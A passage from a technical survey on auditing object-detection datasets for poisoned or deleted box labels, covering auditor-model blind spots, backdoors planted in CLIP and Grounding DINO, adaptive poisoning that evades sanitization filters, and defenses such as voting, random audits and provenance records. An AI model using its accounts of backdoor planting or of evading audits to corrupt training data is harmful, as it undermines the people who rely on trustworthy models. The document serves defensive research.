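A model trained on different data can still have blind spots, such as small objects. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on COCO, three of them open-vocabulary models, using a version of average precision that accounts for annotators' uncertainty. The scores ranged from 14 to 38 for small objects and from 61 to 79 for large ones.

Reviewer models have had little testing on objects that are small, heavily hidden or cut off. Lu and colleagues left out boxes under 20 pixels in both width and height, about 7% of COCO, and the AutoVDC team removed heavily hidden or cut-off objects from KITTI. SAM 3's outline reviewer receives an enlarged crop as well as a wider view, which should help with small objects. If a label has been deleted, however, some model must first propose where to enlarge the image.

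### When the outside model is poisoned

Public models are trained on data that attackers can add to. Many of SAM 3's training images come from the web, and *Semantic Shield* (2024) notes that attackers can publish poisoned samples in the hope that someone collects them for training. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of its training samples.

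A clean model can also acquire a backdoor when it is adapted to new data. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes an attacker who adds a backdoor to Grounding DINO while adapting it to a customer's few hundred labeled images. The trigger can suppress the detection of a nearby object of a chosen class. If the audited data contained the same trigger beside objects whose labels had been deleted, the model would miss those objects too, and the audit would not flag the deletions. Teams should therefore adapt the model themselves, on trusted data.

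A backdoor in the outside model ruins an audit only if its trigger matches the one in the suspect data. Xu and colleagues report that their defense removed the classifier's backdoor even when CLIP also had one, and did not transfer CLIP's backdoor to the classifier. An attacker could put the same trigger in both the outside model and the suspect data, but would have to guess which model the auditor will use or poison data that many models are trained on.

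An auditor who downloads a finished outside model often has no access to its training data, and so cannot screen that data for poisoned samples. With access, the auditor could search for outliers, because poisoned CLIP samples tend to lie far from their neighbors in the model's internal representation. The 2025 detection study searched datasets of millions of images for such outliers in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

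### Combining several auditors

Using several outside models helps most when they fail on different objects. Suppose three models each miss 40% of deleted pedestrians and wrongly flag 10% of good candidates, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag from any one model is enough, the group misses 6% of the deletions but wrongly flags 27% of good candidates. If at least two models must flag a candidate, the group misses 35% and wrongly flags 3%. If all three models miss the same small pedestrians, both rules still miss 40%.

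Published systems use both majority and unanimous voting. VIGOR accepts a proposed outline when two of three models choose it, because full agreement was relatively rare. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which checks labels for 330,000 video clips, accepts a label when all three models approve it and sends any disagreement to people. Requiring unanimity is safer against tampering, because two models with a shared weakness cannot outvote the third.

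*Attend to Evidence* combines models from different families, partly to keep one model's bias from determining the result. Grounding DINO and Qwen propose boxes, and Gemini checks them. Different developers may still train on overlapping web data, so the models could share blind spots or even a backdoor. None of these three systems measured how much a mixed group improves the detection of corrupted box labels.

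### One deleted pedestrian, two auditors

In the earlier example, 1,000 pedestrians have a patch and deleted boxes, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time on a detector trained on this data. Suppose an outside detector would normally find 800 of these pedestrians without the patch. The table shows what happens to the deleted boxes in both audits, with a fine-tuned vision-language model checking the proposals.

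| Step | Self-trained detector | Outside detector | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the pedestrian with confidence above 0.5 | At most 200 | About 760 | Attack success measured on people; 4.7% loss for a clean detector measured on sheep |
| Find no matching label | At most 200 | About 760 | Inferred, assuming no nearby "pedestrian" label matches |
| Confirm the pedestrian in a crop | At most 190 | About 720 | 95% measured on random deletions in KITTI, without a trigger |

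No experiment has tested the whole chain. The figure of 800 is an assumption, and the patch might affect Grounding DINO or a vision-language model more than it affected the clean detector in the sheep experiment. The estimate also doesn't account for how early a reviewer would reach these 720 boxes, which would share the list with natural deletions and objects that the labeling rules leave unlabeled.

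A team with trusted labels could measure most of these steps by pasting patches on labeled pedestrians, deleting their boxes, and counting how many of those pedestrians the outside models find and how high they rank. The result would apply only to triggers similar to the ones the team tried.

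## Attackers who know the audit

The attacks described so far do little to evade a label audit. Chan and colleagues deleted every "person" box from some images and gave every inserted box the same size. Liu and colleagues concentrated on making their mug trigger work at any distance and viewing angle, and did not hide their label changes. An adaptive attacker knows how the audit scores labels and chooses corruptions the audit is unlikely to flag. These corruptions must still change what the detector does.

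### Poison that passes the filters

The best evidence that an attacker can do both comes from simple classifiers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked data sanitization, which discards unusual examples before training. Their attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then discards the most unusual 5% of each class, which is more in total than the attacker added.

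They tested five filters, each with its own measure of how unusual an example is:

- **L2:** its distance from the average of its class.
- **Slab:** the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages.
- **Loss:** its loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison.
- **SVD:** how far it lies outside the main directions in which the data vary.
- **Nearest neighbors:** its distance to the fifth-closest example.

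Of the filters, the loss filter is the most similar to loss inspection. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged each attack by how it did against the filter that limited it most.

| Dataset | Task | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or not | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
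| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Little change |

Existing attacks that were not designed around the filters failed against them. The new attacks work partly because their poisoned examples lie close together. Each example then has near neighbors, and the model is more likely to fit the whole group, because fitting one example fits the others and lowers their loss. A shared trigger has a similar effect on corrupted boxes.

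The loss filter was also the most sensitive to what the attacker knew. It reduced the damage considerably when the defender used a loss function or training algorithm the attacker had not expected. This suggests that auditors should keep their choice of auditor model private, or choose it only after the labels arrive.

### From classifiers to boxes

These results may not apply to detectors. Koh and colleagues attacked linear models, and their attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. They leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks, where even a different random seed might make an attack fail.

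Their attacker controlled the examples as well as the labels. An attack that only flipped labels was much less effective, and an annotation contractor can change only the labels. The filters were fully automatic, so a poisoned example could pass even if a person would have found it absurd. A box audit, by contrast, ends with people looking at the flagged images.

Detectors may also be easier to attack because of the attacker's goal. Koh and colleagues tried to raise the error rate on ordinary data, which requires a large change to the model. A backdoor has to change only the predictions for images with the trigger, which takes less control over the training set.

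A search found no published test in which an attacker designs corrupted boxes to pass a label audit. *ADC* (2021) reports the closest experiment on detectors, which used altered images to attack a detector that was already trained. When the attack was adapted to a consistency check, far more altered images passed the check, but the attack fooled the detector less often.

*ASSET* (2023), which presents a filter for poisoned classification data, offers a template for the missing test. Its adaptive attacker must achieve a low detection rate and a high attack success rate while keeping false alarms low and accuracy on clean data high. A test on boxes could report the same four numbers, measuring the last two after people have repaired the flagged labels. The detection rate alone would not be enough, because corruptions that pass the audit may have no effect on the trained detector.

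### Gaps in the scores and how to close them

The score definitions leave at least four weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. The table lists a check for each, but no one has published a test of any of these checks against an adaptive attacker.

| Gap | Check | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectLab does not penalize a box inserted on empty background | List all labels without a matching prediction and review a crop of each | The list includes correct labels on objects the detector missed |
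| A deleted box belongs to an object detected with low confidence | Keep weak predictions as candidates, and search a random sample of images by hand | Very long candidate lists |
| A relabeling swaps two classes that are easily confused | Compare class counts between annotators, and get a second opinion on these classes | Needs records of who labeled what |
| One bad box is averaged with many good ones in the same image | Rank boxes instead of images | More entries to sort |

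Ranking single boxes is the easiest fix because ObjectLab's library already returns box scores. For inserted boxes, a vision-language model can do the first review of the crops, as in AutoVDC.

Low-confidence objects take more work to cover because the audit has to keep very weak predictions. Penquitt and colleagues kept them on COCO and got 1.1 million candidates. If no model predicts anything at an object's location, only a person searching the image can find the missing box.

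Label changes between confusable classes are difficult to detect because the evidence for each box is weak. Suppose a detector gives a pickup a probability of 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "car". If someone changes the label from "truck" to "car", the classification loss is 0.92, compared with 4.6 for the car labeled "bicycle" in the street scene. ObjectLab would not flag the change, because neither class reaches 0.95. Tkachenko and colleagues note that users can set a separate threshold for each class, which would help if the detector is rarely confident about trucks. A reviewer may still not be sure which label is right. But if one annotator labels half as many trucks as others with similar images, the difference is visible in the counts.

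Finding attacks that leave every label correct, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, requires a separate check of the images. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder to reconstruct slices of images and treat slices with a high reconstruction error as possible trigger patches. They report that this method outperformed existing ones at finding one of the BadDet attacks. Because the method looks for pasted patches, it would not find a trigger that was already part of the scene.

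### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who has to avoid being flagged has fewer choices. In tests by Koh and colleagues, 1% poisoned data raised the error on Dogfish to 8% when the attack didn't have to pass the slab filter, but only to 5% when it did. On MNIST-1-7, the error was 4% without the filter, and the attack had no appreciable effect with it.

An attacker who corrupts boxes is least likely to be caught on objects that the auditor model detects with low confidence, such as small or half-hidden pedestrians. Deleting these labels probably has little effect on how well a detector finds large pedestrians close to the camera, but nobody seems to have measured this.

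The attacker gives up less if the goal is to make the detector overlook distant pedestrians. The YOLOv8 results on KITTI suggest that leaving distant objects unlabeled can train a detector to ignore them. But the number of boxes missing from KITTI was more than half the number it originally had, so these results do not show what a small number of deletions would do.

The number of boxes an attacker must corrupt is also an obstacle. Liezenga and colleagues tried a modified BadDet attack on a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles. It worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of the data, which made them question how practical it is.

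Corrupting more boxes also makes a flag more likely. If the audit has a 1% chance of flagging each of 368 corrupted boxes, and the flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 97.5%, although a single flagged deletion looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Cover from natural errors

The original labels of COCO's 5,000 validation images contain 36,781 boxes. Penquitt and colleagues' loose list has 16,219 natural deletions in the same images. If an attacker deleted 1% of the boxes, or 368, even a perfect method for finding missing boxes would give reviewers 44 natural errors for every deliberate one.

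How much cover an attacker has depends on the dataset and on which objects they choose. The table shows the same calculation for all four datasets. The last column assumes that the attacker deletes only boxes around the larger, clearer objects included in the strict list, and that reviewers can limit their search to those objects.

| Dataset | Deliberate deletions (1% of boxes) | Share of all deletions, loose list | Share of all deletions, strict list |
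|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 626 | 10.7% | 21.9% |
| COCO | 368 | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| KITTI | 396 | 1.7% | 29.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 316 | 8.0% | 29.3% |

Small and ambiguous objects therefore give the attacker by far the most cover. The COCO figure of 2.2% may also be too low. When the experts searched for missing boxes, they found that COCO's original labels lacked 13.1% of the visible objects. That rate implies about 5,500 natural deletions in the validation set, far fewer than the loose list contains, and would raise the deliberate share to 6%. The experts may have counted objects inside a group box as labeled, but the paper does not explain the difference between the two counts.

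A real method would miss many of the deliberate deletions. In the benchmark on natural errors, the adapted ObjectLab had a recall of 27.9% on COCO. At that rate it would find about 103 of the 368 deliberate deletions and miss about 265. It would also raise about 19,600 other flags, or 190 for each deliberate deletion found. The confidence ranking, with a recall of 51.1%, would miss about 180.

These figures cover all types of natural error together, so recall for an attack could be higher or lower. Boxes that an attacker deletes at random should be easier to find than naturally missing ones, as simulated deletions are, but an adaptive attacker would not choose boxes at random.

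### If people correct every flag

The auditor arguably doesn't need to know which errors are deliberate. Restoring a pedestrian box has the same effect on training whether an attacker deleted it or an annotator overlooked it. If people correct every flagged error, the intent behind those errors no longer matters, and fixing the thousands of natural ones among them improves the dataset.

This works only if reviewers have time to cover the whole list. Suppose the finder is perfect but reviewers can restore only 2,000 of the 16,587 missing boxes. If the deliberate deletions are spread evenly through the list, reviewers restore about 44 of them and leave 324. More remain if the attacker can push the deletions toward the end of the list.

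COCO's training set shows how large the budget would have to be. It has 118,000 images, about 24 times as many as the validation set. If the confidence ranking raised flags at the same rate, it would produce about 770,000. At the speeds Penquitt and colleagues measured, one answer per flag would take about 490 hours, and eleven answers about 4,500 hours. Their entire project had a budget of 5,000 hours, and they left out COCO's training set because it was too large.

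Correcting flagged boxes also does not fix boxes that were never flagged, such as the 265 in the ObjectLab example, or stop an attacker who is still labeling data. If the errors come from one contractor, the auditor needs to know this to recheck that contractor's other images and refuse the next delivery.

### Random audits

A random audit doesn't use a score, so an attacker cannot avoid it by choosing boxes with good scores. People draw a random sample of images and search each one for errors of every kind. If a share p of the images is corrupted, the chance that a sample of n images includes at least one of them is

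1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1%, 299 images give a 95% chance. The size of the dataset hardly matters, but the rate of corruption does:

| Corrupted images | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor should draw the sample after the labels arrive, because an attacker who knows which images people will check can leave them alone.

Most teams would have time to check a sample of 299 images. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took an average of 2.5 seconds to search one COCO image for one class and mark what was missing. At that rate, one person would need about 17 hours to search 299 images for all 80 classes. KITTI has seven classes and took 3.5 seconds per search, so the same number of images would take about two hours. Drawing and checking the boxes would take more time.

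Reviewers may not recognize an attack even when the sample includes a corrupted image. If they notice the corruption in only 80% of corrupted images, they need to review 373 images, rather than 299, for the same 95% chance of noticing at least one. They also have to distinguish the attack from natural errors. At the rate on COCO's loose list, 299 images contain about 970 natural deletions and perhaps three images that an attacker has changed. Reviewers need several examples to recognize a pattern, and a 95% chance of including at least five corrupted images requires a sample of a little over 900.

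A random audit is a more reliable way to measure what the ranked audit misses. If reviewers find 100 errors in the random sample and the scoring method had flagged 30 of them, its recall on this dataset is roughly 30%. If the 70 missed errors include many inserted boxes, or many deleted boxes for pedestrians beside the same kind of vehicle, the auditor has found a weakness in the method that someone may be exploiting.

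### Error counts by annotator, class and batch

Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are suited to independent errors, whereas an attacker can coordinate them. Coordination can make each corrupted example look normal, but it may leave a pattern in the totals.

Suppose one contractor labeled 5% of the COCO validation images and made all 368 deliberate deletions. Those images would normally contain about 811 natural deletions, so the total would rise 45%, to 1,179. No single missing box would look unusual, but the contractor would have left out a fifth of the boxes that the original annotators drew in those images.

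The difference is harder to see in unreviewed flags. With ObjectLab's precision and recall, the number of flags in the contractor's share would rise from about 980 to 1,080, or 10%. Ordinary differences between annotators could easily be larger. The number of errors confirmed by human reviewers would rise from about 340 to 440, or 30%. Auditors should therefore compare confirmed errors, even if they can check only a sample of flags from each annotator.

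An attacker could avoid this check by spreading the 368 deletions evenly over 20 annotators, which would raise each total by only 2.3%. The attacker would need to control many accounts or have access to the label file after the annotators have finished. The auditor could instead compare counts by class or type of scene, since an attack aimed at one class still has to change that class's labels. But too many comparisons produce false alarms. Twenty annotators and 80 classes give 1,600 combinations, and a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 16 of them by chance.

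Counts per batch can also reveal deletions when the evidence for each box is too weak to flag it. If a batch contains 100 deleted pedestrians and the detector predicts each with a confidence of 0.3, none of them would rank high on the list of suspected errors. But if the confidences are accurate probabilities, they add up to 30 more pedestrians than the labels contain. An auditor could compare this surplus across batches. There seems to be no published test of the idea, and it would fail if the detector had learned to give the deleted pedestrians a confidence near zero.

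Another batch check could adapt Reject on Negative Impact, a defense that Koh and colleagues describe. The defense trains a model on trusted data with and without one suspect example, and rejects the example if the model changes significantly. Retraining a detector for every box would take far too long, but retraining it for every batch may be possible. The test images would have to include the trigger, though, because a backdoor may barely affect accuracy on clean images.

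### Repeated annotation

When two people label the same image independently, a deliberate error by one of them shows up as a disagreement. If an attacker controls 5% of the annotators and the team assigns images at random, the attacker controls both annotators for only 0.25% of images. In a set of 5,000, that is about 12 images, compared with 250 if only one person labels each image. This protection requires that annotators cannot choose their images or see who else has labeled them.

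The three-step process of Penquitt and colleagues provides some of this protection. Later searchers added the objects that earlier ones had missed, so one person could not delete an object by leaving it out. An inserted box would still have to pass the class vote.

This protection takes a lot of labor. The 5,000 hours average about 84 seconds for each of the roughly 215,000 objects in the new labels. It would take less time to repeat the annotation only for a random sample of images or for classes where errors are most dangerous, such as pedestrians. The sample would also provide error counts for each annotator.

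Repeating the annotation does not help when the annotators share a weakness. The new labels still missed some visible objects, because several people can overlook the same distant figure. Penquitt and colleagues also used a single provider, which is enough for studying honest mistakes, but someone who controlled that provider could corrupt every repetition. An auditor worried about this would need a second set of labels from another company.

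### Provenance records

Provenance records list where each image came from, who labeled it and when, and who changed the label afterwards. A team can use them to count errors by annotator and to keep each source in one fold during cross-validation. They also reduce the work of responding to an attack, since a team that finds ten deliberate errors from one account can relabel that account's images instead of the whole dataset.

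Knowing when an example was added can be as useful as knowing who added it. Koh and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Cretu and colleagues that used the time at which each example entered the training set, on the assumption that an attack would appear only in short intervals. The same reasoning applies to boxes if the attacker has access for only a few days, but not if a contractor deletes a few boxes every day for a year.

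Records are also the simplest defense against changes made after annotation. The annotation company can compute a cryptographic hash of each label file (a short code computed from the file's contents) and send it to the team through a separate channel. The team then computes the hash again before training, and if the file has changed, the two hashes will differ. Matching hashes do not mean that the labels were correct when the company computed the first hash.

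Someone who controls the record system can falsify the records along with the labels. The person who publishes a poisoned dataset, as in Chan and colleagues' threat model, can also invent its history. A team that downloads such a dataset can group the images by camera, location or visible content, but to check the labels it has to draw its own random sample and pay its own annotators.
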